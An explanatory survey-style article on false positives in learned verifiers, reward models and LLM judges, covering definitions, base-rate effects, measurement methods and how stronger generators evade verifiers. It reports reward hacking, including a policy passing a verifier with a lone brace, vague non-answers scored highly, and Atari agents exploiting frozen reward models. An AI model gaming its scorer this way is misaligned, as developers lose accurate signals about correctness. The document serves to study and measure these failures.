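# False positives in learned verifiers and reward models: how wrong outputs get accepted, and how often

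## How learned scorers select outputs and what counts as a false positive

A learned scorer is a machine-learning model that gives another model's output a score or a verdict of accept or reject. Developers of large language models (LLMs) rely on learned scorers because LLMs can produce answers much faster than people can check them. The model that writes the answers is called the generator, or the policy while developers are training it on the scores, and each answer is a candidate. A selector combines a scorer with a rule for choosing candidates by their scores, such as "take the highest" or "accept anything above 0.5". A false positive is an invalid candidate that the selector accepts.

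A false negative, where the scorer rejects a valid candidate, mostly wastes computing time, since the generator can try again. A false positive reaches the user, or enters the next model's training data, marked as approved.

### Kinds of scorer and what they learn from

An outcome reward model gives one number to a whole response. For mathematics, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe, developers usually label each sampled solution by whether its final answer is correct and train the model to predict that label. Its output then works as an estimated probability of correctness, and the usual name for such a model is a verifier. Conversation and summarising have no answer key, so people compare two responses and mark the better one. The model learns a score *r* under which the preferred response probably wins:

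$$P(y^{+}\text{ beats }y^{-}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the fit unchanged (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023, *Helping or Herding?*). A reward model of this kind therefore has no natural threshold for accepting an output, and no false positive rate until someone picks one.

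A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, given the problem and the steps before it. For the PRM800K dataset, human annotators marked individual steps as right or wrong, which is expensive. A cheaper method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a generator finish the solution many times from a given step and uses the share of finishes that reach the known answer as the step's label. This label measures how likely the generator is to reach the answer from that step, not whether the step is right, so a faulty step gets a good label if the generator tends to recover from it. To rank whole solutions, the developer combines the step scores into one number, such as the lowest score, the last score or the product.

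An LLM judge is a language model that gives its verdict in words. Developers often use a model that wasn't trained to judge and set the grading standard in a prompt. The prompt for olympiad-level proofs in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tells the model to act as a verifier, not a solver, to check every step, and to fail any solution that reaches a correct answer through flawed reasoning, guesses or gaps. Other developers fine-tune the judge on verdicts written by a stronger model, or use the probability of the word "Yes" as a numerical score.

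Some judges also receive a reference answer, so they mostly have to decide whether two expressions, such as 3/4 and 0.75, mean the same thing. Without a reference, a judge has to work out whether the candidate is right, which can be as hard as solving the problem.

### Three uses

In filtering, the simplest use, developers generate many solutions, keep the ones the selector accepts, and train a model on them or give them to human reviewers.

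In best-of-N, the generator draws N candidates for one question and the selector submits the one with the highest score *v*:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} v(y_i)$$

When a scorer picks the highest-scoring of N candidates, a single false positive makes the output wrong if it outscores every valid candidate. A larger N makes such a false positive more likely.

In reinforcement learning, the score serves as the reward. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples a group of responses to one prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely. It does not separately check whether those responses are correct. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe that the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. The policy may then raise its score through features the designer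 never meant to reward, which is called reward hacking.

### The rates, and why the base rate matters

Three ratios describe a selector that accepts or rejects.

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{valid outputs accepted}}{\text{all valid outputs}} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{invalid outputs accepted}}{\text{all invalid outputs}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{valid outputs accepted}}{\text{all outputs accepted}}$$

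The true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) start from what is true and ask what the selector does. Someone holding an accepted output is in the reverse position and needs the precision, which also depends on how often the generator is right. If *s* is the valid share of the generator's outputs, then the selector accepts a share *s*·TPR + (1 − *s*)·FPR of everything, as Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, write it, and so

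$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\cdot\text{TPR}}{s\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-s)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

If 100 of 1,000 outputs are right, a selector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20% accepts 95 of the right outputs and 180 of the 900 wrong ones. Of the 275 accepted outputs, 65% are wrong. A program that drew outputs until the selector accepted one would stop after 3.6 draws on average, and would end with a wrong answer about two times in three.

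With the same selector, the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong depends on how often the generator is right. If half of the 1,000 outputs are right, the selector accepts 475 right outputs and 100 wrong ones, so 17% of those it accepts are wrong. If ten are right, about 95% of those it accepts are wrong. TPR and FPR are the same in all these cases, and so is Youden's index (TPR minus FPR), a common one-number summary of a classifier.

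When right answers are rare, precision depends almost entirely on the FPR. In the first case, accepting the last five right answers would only lower the wrong share of accepted outputs from 65% to 64%. Raising precision to 90% with one output in ten right would require cutting the FPR from 20% to about 1.2%.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent on 700 of Paul Erdős's questions that a public database listed as open, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. The agent's built-in natural-language verifier accepted 212 responses. Mathematicians could definitively grade 200 of them and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant.

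The team graded only the answers the verifier accepted, so the FPR is unknown. If each of the remaining 488 problems yielded one wrong answer, which the verifier rejected, the FPR would be about 22%. That is a rough guess, because the agent may have tried several answers per problem or none, but it shows how two-thirds of accepted answers can be wrong even when the FPR is close to that of the worked example.

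### Three quantities with one name

Papers use "false positive rate" for different ratios. Gupta and Joshi use it in the standard statistical sense, the probability that a verifier rewards a response given that it is incorrect. Other papers use it for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which statisticians call the false discovery rate (1 minus precision). The 68.5% figure for the Erdős problems is a false discovery rate.

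*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a false positive differently, as a solution with a correct final answer but flawed reasoning. It calculates the rate by dividing the number of these solutions by the number of solutions that an automatic answer check marks correct.

| Quantity | Numerator | Denominator | In the worked example |
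|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, statistical sense | wrong outputs accepted | all wrong outputs | 180 / 900 = 20% |
| False discovery rate | wrong outputs accepted | all accepted outputs | 180 / 275 = 65% |
| Flawed-reasoning rate | right final answers with invalid reasoning | all right final answers | needs a reading of the reasoning |

The flawed-reasoning rate is the false discovery rate of a program that selects outputs by comparing only their final answers, with sound reasoning as the standard. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. Whether that counts as a false positive depends on what the selector is for. It does if someone wants a valid derivation, or wants to train a model on valid derivations,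 but not if they need only the number.

Papers that share this definition may still count false positives differently. Wang and colleagues let their annotators overlook minor errors that do not affect the answer. Mang and colleagues count such errors as a separate category, which makes up 15 of the 131 flaws their annotators recorded. An example is a solution that finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value.

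The choice of problems also affects how often correct answers come from flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions because a small baseline model never reached the right answer to them through sound reasoning. On these questions, they found flawed reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5-thinking and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Because of how the questions were selected, these figures are not representative of ordinary problems.

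"Hallucination" is also ambiguous. Most writers use it for invented or false content in a generator's output. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses it that way for answers about images, and separates obvious hallucinations, which people readily notice, from elusive ones, which they struggle to identify. In discussions of verifiers, the word can also mean a high score that nothing in the candidate justifies, for which "false positive" is the clearer name. Either fault can occur without the other, since a scorer may correctly reject an invented citation or give full marks to an empty reply that invents nothing.

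### Two causes

Training determines a scorer's behaviour only on inputs that resemble its training data. Many different functions fit the same labelled examples equally well, but they can give very different scores to an unfamiliar input because the training objective doesn't cover it. A mismatch between training inputs and later inputs is called distribution shift.

Eisenstein and colleagues showed that reward models can be almost equally accurate on new examples from the training distribution and still choose different outputs. They trained 25 reward models per task and model size on the same task data, varying only the random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning. The smallest models, judging summaries of Reddit posts, averaged 65.8% accuracy on new examples, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of the same 16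 candidates, their choices differed more than half the time.

Some of that disagreement is to be expected among close candidates. The scores are better evidence, because models from other pretraining runs rated the winning output clearly lower than did models from the same run as the model that had picked it. These were small models from 2023, with at most 3 billion parameters, but Liu and colleagues still find that many reward models generalise unreliably to new domains, difficulty levels and reasoning formats.

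*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a policy that learned during training to get past a mathematics verifier by submitting only an opening brace, "{". The verifier had presumably been trained on few such answers, if any. A verifier can score unfamiliar outputs too low or too high, but selecting the highest-scoring output favors those scored too high.

A scorer can also accept a wrong answer that imitates rigour, even when the input looks ordinary. Correct answers in the training data tended to have numbered steps, a stated check and a confident conclusion, so the scorer learned to reward those features. A wrong answer with the same features therefore still gets a high score.

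*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) reports crude false positives from pilot experiments for two models that reason about images. After more than 500 training iterations against a lax verifier, the policy was answering a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a relativity question with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Both replies are worded like answers but don't give a specific value, yet some LLM-based reward models gave them high reward.

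Mang and colleagues give a longer example. The problem asks for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation, and the correct pair is *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1. The model writes its solution in numbered steps. It states this pair without deriving it, tests it only for *n* = 1, and ends with a step labeled as verification. In that step it wrongly treats *f*(*f*(*n*)) as a square, calculates that the pair fails the equation, and in the next line concludes that the pair is the only solution.

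An answer check accepts this solution because its final answer is correct. The solution then becomes a positive example for a scorer trained on such checks. Wang and colleagues warn that such solutions can enter the training data of process reward models in this way.

The causes can act together, since a reply like "a correct number between 0 and 10" is probably rare in training data too. Comparing scores from several independently trained scorers is a rough way to tell the causes apart. In one example from Eisenstein and colleagues, a single reward model gave an off-topic reply a positive score, and combining it with other models reduced the error. In another, every model in the group scored a long, unresponsive reply favorably, so no way of combining their scores could have caught the error.

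### Origin in the Atari experiments of 2018

The problem is older than LLM judges. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and training an agent to maximise it. To show how an agent can exploit a learned reward model, the paper cited an experiment from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The reward model learned from comparisons between clips of play about 1.7 seconds long, and new comparisons normally kept arriving while the agent trained. Ibarz and colleagues froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. In three of the nine games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the reward model's estimate rose while the game's own score plummeted. They found persistent exploitation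 only with frozen feedback; otherwise annotators could mark down a loophole soon after the agent began to use it. Leike and colleagues thought a better reward model could in principle remove such loopholes, but called the question of whether this would work in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

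## Measuring the false positive rate on ordinary outputs

The baseline false positive rate is the share of a generator's invalid answers that a scorer accepts when nobody is trying to fool it. To measure it, a tester samples questions like those the system will face and has the generator answer them at its usual settings. The tester labels each answer valid or invalid without using the scorer, then runs the scorer and counts the invalid answers it accepts.

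The tester should fix the acceptance threshold before looking at these labels. Trying several thresholds on the same answers and reporting the one with the best result makes the false positive rate look lower than it will be in use.

Labelling only the accepted answers takes fewer labels, but it gives the false discovery rate rather than the FPR, as with the Erdős problems. A better way to save labels is to label a random sample from the accepted answers and another from the rejected ones, then scale the number of wrong answers in each sample up to the size of its group. In the earlier worked example, the selector accepted 275 of 1,000 outputs and rejected 725. Labelling 100 from each group might turn up 65 wrong answers among the accepted and 99 among the rejected. Scaled up, that is about 179 wrong answers accepted and 718 rejected, so the FPR is about 20%, estimated with 200 labels instead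 of 1,000.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the same kind of scaling to track the false negative rate (FNR), the share of valid outputs that the scorer rejects. While a policy trains against a rule-based answer checker, they send a random fraction of the rejected answers to TinyV, a small LLM verifier. They then divide the number that TinyV accepts by that fraction to estimate how many right answers the checker rejected. The method assumes that every answer the checker accepts is right. It also depends on TinyV's accuracy, and Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own FPR is unreported.

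### Where the labels come from

If the labels wrongly mark some valid outputs as invalid, a good scorer will accept most of them, and the tester will count those acceptances as false positives. Let *e* be the share of "invalid" outputs that are really valid. If the label mistakes are unrelated to the scorer's own, the tester measures

$$\text{measured FPR} = (1-e)\cdot\text{FPR} + e\cdot\text{TPR}$$

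Answer keys often cause this error. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected. It found that 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the key in language, formatting or notation. With that value of *e*, a scorer with a true FPR of 20% and a TPR of 95% would appear to have an FPR of 49%. How often a checker rejects correct answers depends heavily on its settings. In another audit they cite, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

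Much of the error in the measured rate takes little work to correct, because it comes from answers that the key rejects and the scorer accepts. If a person reads only those answers and removes the correct ones, the measured rate in this example falls from 49% to 19%.

The opposite labelling mistake, marking a wrong output as correct, removes that output from the count. A panel of stronger LLM judges can lower the measured false positive rate this way if it makes the same mistakes as the scorer. Suppose 100 outputs are wrong and the scorer accepts 20 of them. The panel marks 15 of the 100 as correct, including 12 of the 20 that the scorer accepted. The tester then sees 8 false positives among 85 invalid outputs, or 9% instead of 20%. Adding judges may not help much, because their errors can overlap. In one study in the survey, nine leading judges made such similar errors that they provided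 only about as much information as two independent votes.

Expert readers can follow an unusual argument unless it is beyond their ability. Mang and colleagues dropped four problems from their study of flawed solutions because the annotators couldn't solve them or weren't sure they had understood the solution. Such problems are likely to be hard for the scorer too, so leaving them out probably makes it look better.

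Formal proof checking can also accept wrong outputs. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step, but it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not mean what the original problem meant. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings. These included statements so weak that proving them showed nothing, which lets bad outputs pass as valid, and statements that nobody could prove, which makes good outputs look invalid. A failed search for a proof is also only weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

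Whatever the source of truth, the labeller has to see enough of the output and the reference to judge whether the output is valid. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, express this using conditional entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty. Let *C* be whether a response is valid and *T* everything the verifier sees. If *H*(*C* | *T*) is above zero, even an ideal verifier will sometimes be wrong. A key that holds only final answers leaves this uncertainty whenever validity depends on the reasoning. Lu and colleagues therefore give the reward model a full reference solution to compare with the response when they train a model to answer questions about images.

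### How many labels are enough

The margin of error depends on the number of invalid outputs, not on the total number of labels. If the scorer accepts a share *p* of *n* independent invalid outputs, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 invalid outputs and a measured FPR of 20%, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 28%. Reducing the margin to 4 points takes 400 invalid outputs, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,540. If the generator is right 90% of the time, a tester who labels outputs at random needs about 1,000 labels to find 100 invalid ones.

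The formula breaks down when the scorer accepts none of the invalid outputs, because it then gives a margin of zero. A scorer with a true FPR of *p* accepts none of *n* invalid outputs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 95% confidence, then, the FPR is at most about 1% if the scorer accepts none of 300 invalid outputs, and at most about 10% if it accepts none of 30. In the earlier example, where one output in ten was right, 90% precision required an FPR of about 1.2%. Confirming that rate with the same confidence would take about 250 invalid outputs with none accepted.

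These figures all assume independent outputs. Testers often sample several answers to each question, and a scorer that accepts one wrong answer to a question is more likely to accept another. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a rule checker's failures on eight answers to the same prompt, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. If a scorer's false positives were that strongly correlated, 100 wrong answers in groups of eight would carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 8 points to 17. For the same number of labels, sampling more questions with fewer answers each gives a more precise estimate.

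El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, needed both error rates at once. They correct a policy's rewards for the scorer's mistakes by dividing by *J* = 1 − FPR − FNR, which is Youden's index, so a relative error in *J* carries straight over to the rewards. To keep that error below δ with probability at least 1 − η, they show that it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2}\,\log\frac{4}{\eta}$$

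outputs of each kind, valid and invalid. For a *J* of 0.5, a 10% error and 95% confidence, that comes to about 3,500 of each. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the usual approximation would ask for roughly 600 if both error rates were 25%.

### Published baselines

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates from many papers. They cite results from Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where an LLM verifier had an FPR of 33.6% and an FNR of 16.2%. A rule-based checker had no false positives and an FNR of 10.4%. Like that LLM verifier, most model-based verifiers in the survey lean towards accepting. Gupta and Joshi name one exception, Nvidia's mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which had an FPR of 2.0% and an FNR of 39.2%.

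The AceMath figures come from El Mansouri and colleagues, who used an easier test, the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. They set aside 20% of the training problems, made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers in them, and counted any score above zero as an acceptance. They tested a second mathematics model, Llama3.1-8B-ORM, the same way. For RM-Mistral-7B, they used programming problems and inserted bugs into correct code.

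The last column of the table applies the precision formula to each pair of rates, assuming that one output in ten is right.

| Scorer | Test | FPR | FNR | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0% |
| LLM verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 78% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K, altered numbers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 23% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K, altered numbers | 21.6% | 32.4% | 74% |
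| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS code, inserted bugs | 53% | 23.3% | 86% |

AceMath-7B-RM and the LLM verifier have similar values of Youden's index, 0.59 and 0.50, but very different shares of wrong answers among those they accept. Someone filtering the outputs of a weak generator would much prefer AceMath-7B-RM, if the 2.0% figure is accurate.

There are two reasons to doubt that it would. The first is that the number of test items is unclear. El Mansouri and colleagues report 747 of each kind, but the rates in their appendix include 0.2157 and 0.3235, and no whole number out of 747 rounds to either. All four GSM8K rates would fit 102 items of each kind. AceMath's true FPR would probably lie between 1% and 3% if it accepted 15 of 747 items, but could be as high as 7% if it accepted 2 of 102.

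The wrong answers also didn't come from a generator. A number changed by hand usually contradicts the lines around it, whereas a model that misreads a problem can write a wrong but internally consistent solution. The second kind of mistake seems harder to catch, so the false positive rate on a generator's own outputs may well be higher.

Whether a scorer tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends largely on what it checks. A rule-based checker accepts only answers it can match to the key, so it seldom accepts a wrong answer but often rejects a right one in an unexpected form. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics, such checkers reach a precision of at least 0.99 and accept 86% to 93% of right answers on average. On general-science questions, where answers probably take more varied forms, the checkers accept only 35% to 58% of right answers.

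An LLM judge can recognise a right answer in an unusual form, but the same flexibility lets it accept a wrong answer that looks plausible. Outputs that verifiers disagree about are usually wrong, which suggests that the verifiers accepting them are too lenient. These are only tendencies, and Gupta and Joshi found exceptions in every family of scorer. A rule that tests only a proxy for correctness can accept too many wrong outputs, and repair tests written by an LLM mostly erred by rejecting good code.

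A reward model's threshold also affects whether it makes more false positives or false negatives. Lowering the threshold makes any scorer accept more outputs, both right and wrong. Zero has no special meaning on a scale learned from comparisons, so a low false positive rate alongside a high false negative rate may partly reflect where the testers set the threshold. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at many thresholds would show whether a low false positive rate comes from a strict threshold or a good scorer.

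### Right answers with invalid reasoning

If a valid solution must also have sound reasoning, labels based on final answers will mark flawed solutions as valid whenever they reach the right answer. Someone has to read the solutions to find out how often this happens.

Wang and colleagues had annotators check solutions for serious flaws, then compared two accuracies. Automatic accuracy counts every solution whose final answer matches the key, while manual accuracy counts only those in which annotators found no serious flaw. If automatic accuracy were 60% and a fifth of the solutions with correct answers had serious flaws, manual accuracy would be 48%.

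The tests covered general-purpose Llama models and Qwen models specialised in mathematics, on three sets of competition problems. For each problem, either a reward model chose which of up to 256 sampled solutions to grade, or a process reward model guided a step-by-step search. Both accuracies generally rose with more sampling, but the gap between them persisted. The flawed share was higher on harder problems and for the general models. On AIME, a US competition, a specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower share than Llama-3.1-70B. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and none writes the long chains of reasoning that became common afterwards.

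In one example, Llama-3.1-70B gives a careful-looking answer to an AIME counting problem, in seven steps with separate headings. The steps describe deriving a formula, simplifying it and calculating a ratio, but they contain no derivation or calculation, and the correct answer, 245, appears at the end. In another example, the model miscalculates ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318 instead of 3.847, but its final answer is still correct because the problem needs only the whole-number part.

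Mang and colleagues sorted such flaws into six types, using solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they had trained on final answers alone. The most common type, with 34 of 131 flaws, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0. Another 21 were what they call miracle steps, where disconnected or invalid reasoning leads abruptly to the correct result.

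To find out where miracle steps come from, the researchers made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one about 6% of the time. The correct answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems where its solution had other flaws. The researchers think the model had probably memorised some answers during pretraining, though they describe the link to miracle steps as a correlation.

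They then tested four stronger models on the 32 questions described earlier, which the small model had answered correctly only through invalid reasoning. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning was 13.8% for GPT-5-thinking, 29.6% (8 of 27) for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 42.3% (11 of 26) for Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking, and 48% for o4-mini.

Because of that selection, these are not population rates, and the shares on ordinary questions are probably lower. The samples are also small. The 95% intervals are roughly 4% to 32% for GPT-5-thinking and 28% to 69% for o4-mini, so even the ranking of the models is uncertain.

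Reading solutions by hand is slow, so both groups tried using models instead. Wang and colleagues gave 453 solutions to two large open models and GPT-4o, and none detected the flawed ones satisfactorily. Mang and colleagues did better with Gemini-2.5-Pro, which reached an F1 score of 0.90 against expert annotators. F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that are flawed with the share of flawed solutions that the model flags. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-4B scored 0.55 with the same list of flaws in its prompt. Stronger models seem to be better at this, but F1 also depends on how common flawed solutions are in the test set, so a tester should check a model judge against experts on the solutions at hand.

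### What a reported rate must state

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol because papers rarely describe a verifier in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors. Papers following the protocol would report the verifier's name and version, its settings for extracting answers, and whether it judges single steps or whole responses. Extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. The grader that produces a paper's final results needs its own description, since it is often a different program from the verifier.

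Under the protocol, authors should report both the FPR and the FNR, or Youden's index with an interval, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They should also report results by problem and by category alongside the averages, and audit the reference labels.

Authors should also report how often the verifier returns no usable verdict. If a judge accepts 20 of 100 wrong outputs, rejects 70 and gives no usable verdict on 10, the FPR is 20% if a missing verdict counts as a rejection, 22% if the tester drops those outputs, and 30% if the system accepts them.

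The protocol doesn't specify the acceptance threshold, but a reward model's false positive rate means little without it. Readers also need the number of invalid outputs and the number of questions they came from, because a confidence interval that treats several answers to one question as independent will be too narrow. To calculate precision, they need the share of the generator's outputs that were valid. Reports should also state the denominator, since "false positive rate" has several meanings in this literature.

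The protocol's last step is for authors to release the verdicts and the code. Readers could then use the individual verdicts to recount the acceptances behind a figure like AceMath's 2.0%, change the threshold, or relabel the outputs by a stricter standard.

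## Measuring again when the generator changes

A scorer's false positive rate depends on the generator whose outputs it scores. When a developer replaces the generator, the scorer receives different wrong answers, and the share it accepts can change a great deal even if the scorer stays the same. The rate usually rises if the new generator is stronger. A weak model's wrong solutions often contain slips that a careful reader would notice, such as bad arithmetic or a line that contradicts an earlier one. A stronger model makes fewer of these slips, so a larger share of its wrong solutions looks right.

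### Fifteen models checking one another

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested this with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, using each model as both generator and verifier. They took problems from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that require reasoning about a text or a scientific problem. Each model answered each problem 64 times, and the researchers drew eight of the 64 answers, four right and four wrong where possible. The verifiers saw no reference answer. They wrote out their reasoning and then judged each answer correct or incorrect.

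A stronger generator fails mostly on harder problems, and the difficulty of those problems could itself change a verifier's error rate. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the true negative rate, the share of wrong answers rejected, only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. They counted one wrong answer per generator for each problem, so every generator had equal weight.

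Verifiers accepted most right answers whichever model wrote them. The TPR was mostly above 0.7 and came close to 1 for the strongest generators. The true negative rate changed much more. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, so its FPR rose from 32% to 83%. The true negative rate fell as generators got stronger in all three subjects and for nearly all verifiers. The same drop occurred with a larger verifier (Qwen3-235B), with two verifiers that reason at length before answering, and when the verifier was told to solve the problem itself first.

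A developer who relied on the old FPR would badly overestimate the verifier. Suppose the generator's accuracy rises from 50% to 80% and the verifier's TPR stays at 95%. With the old FPR of 32%, the precision formula predicts that 8% of the new generator's accepted answers will be wrong. With the new FPR of 83%, it predicts 18%. Without a verifier, 20% would be wrong, so the verifier now barely lowers the error rate.

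Zhou and colleagues saw this when they used GPT-4o to filter answers. Filtering helped weak and medium generators most. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, it cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. On the same problems, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy only from 93.8% to 95.4%, although that model had little room to improve. A better verifier didn't help strong generators much either. Neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised their accuracy by more than about 10 points, even at the difficulty level where filtering helped most.

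To find out why strong generators' errors are harder to catch, the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 wrong responses for surface-level errors: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. The share of wrong responses with at least one such error fell as the generators became more capable.

In one example, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly says that picking 2 and an odd prime gives an odd sum, but then counts that case as even and gets a probability of 1. The correct answer is 13/18, and Qwen2.5-72B rejects the solution. Stronger generators more often overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake, so their solutions contain no contradiction to find.

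This explanation is plausible, but the count doesn't prove it. GPT-4.1-mini may also overlook more surface-level errors when the surrounding text is well written, and then the count would fall for the same reason as the true negative rate. A more direct test would compare generators only on wrong answers without such errors. If verifiers accepted these answers equally often from weak and strong generators, the strong generators' fewer surface-level errors would explain the whole effect.

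### Unit tests

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. How the program reads doesn't affect the result, so these tests show whether stronger generators' errors are accepted even when persuasive writing can't help.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured the FPR of the original tests in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, using the much larger HumanEval+ test suite to judge correctness. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The FPR tended to be higher for more accurate generators, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 generators on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten on a second benchmark, MBPP+.

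The wrong programs that pass are often nearly right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), whose samples Iyengar reused, describes a task to return only the positive numbers in a list. One solution also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Part of the rise from 1.5% to 31% may come from differences in the tasks each model fails. GPT-4o writes wrong programs for fewer tasks than Vicuna-7B does, and those may be the tasks with the weakest tests, where a model can easily miss a requirement that the original tests don't check. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, who held the tasks fixed, Iyengar averaged over each generator's own failures.

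Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates. This can be consistent with the FPRs above because they measure the false discovery rate, which is the share of passing programs that are wrong. If Vicuna-7B solved 10% of tasks and GPT-4o solved 85%, those FPRs would make about 12% of Vicuna-7B's passing programs wrong, against 5% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's share would be lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though each is much more likely to pass.

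### Shifted scores and lost discrimination

A developer can make a reward model stricter by raising its threshold, but can make a set of unit tests stricter only by adding tests. Iyengar checked whether a new threshold would undo the effect of a stronger generator. Nineteen reward models scored MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B. With the same threshold for both generators, 16 of the 19 accepted a larger share of the 70B model's wrong answers than of the 8B model's. If the generator made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about four times in a thousand.

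Iyengar then gave each generator its own threshold, set so that the reward model accepted 90% of that generator's right answers. With these thresholds, only 9 of the 19 reward models accepted more of the 70B model's wrong answers, about as many as expected by chance.

This probably happened because these reward models generally gave the 70B model's answers higher scores, whether they were right or wrong. A fixed threshold then accepts more of both, and raising it by as much as the scores rose restores the old rates. Recalibrating the threshold can't help if the scores of wrong answers have moved closer to those of right ones, because the scorer is then worse at telling them apart.

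The table shows both cases for an invented scorer. Its scores for right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the old threshold of 0.72 accepts 90% of the old generator's right answers.

| Generator | Average score, wrong answers | Average score, right answers | TPR at old threshold | FPR at old threshold | FPR after resetting TPR to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
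| Old | 0 | 2 | 90% | 24% | 24% |
| New, all scores shifted up | 0.5 | 2.5 | 96% | 41% | 24% |
| New, discrimination lost | 1 | 2 | 90% | 61% | 61% |

When discrimination is lost, the developer can return the FPR to 24% only by raising the threshold to 1.72, which would reject 39% of the right answers. The TPR helps distinguish this case from a shift. If the TPR rises with the FPR, at least part of the change may be a shift. If the TPR stays the same while the FPR rises, a new threshold can lower the FPR only by rejecting more right answers.

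The results from Zhou and colleagues are harder to classify because their verifiers gave only yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 90% of the right answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a pure shift that raised its FPR from 32% to 83% would also raise its TPR to 99.7%. That is possible, since verifiers accepted nearly all right answers from the strongest generators. Settling the question would require a graded score from the judge, such as the probability it gives to "Correct" or the share of repeated runs in which it accepts the answer. The judge's verdicts become much less useful in either case.

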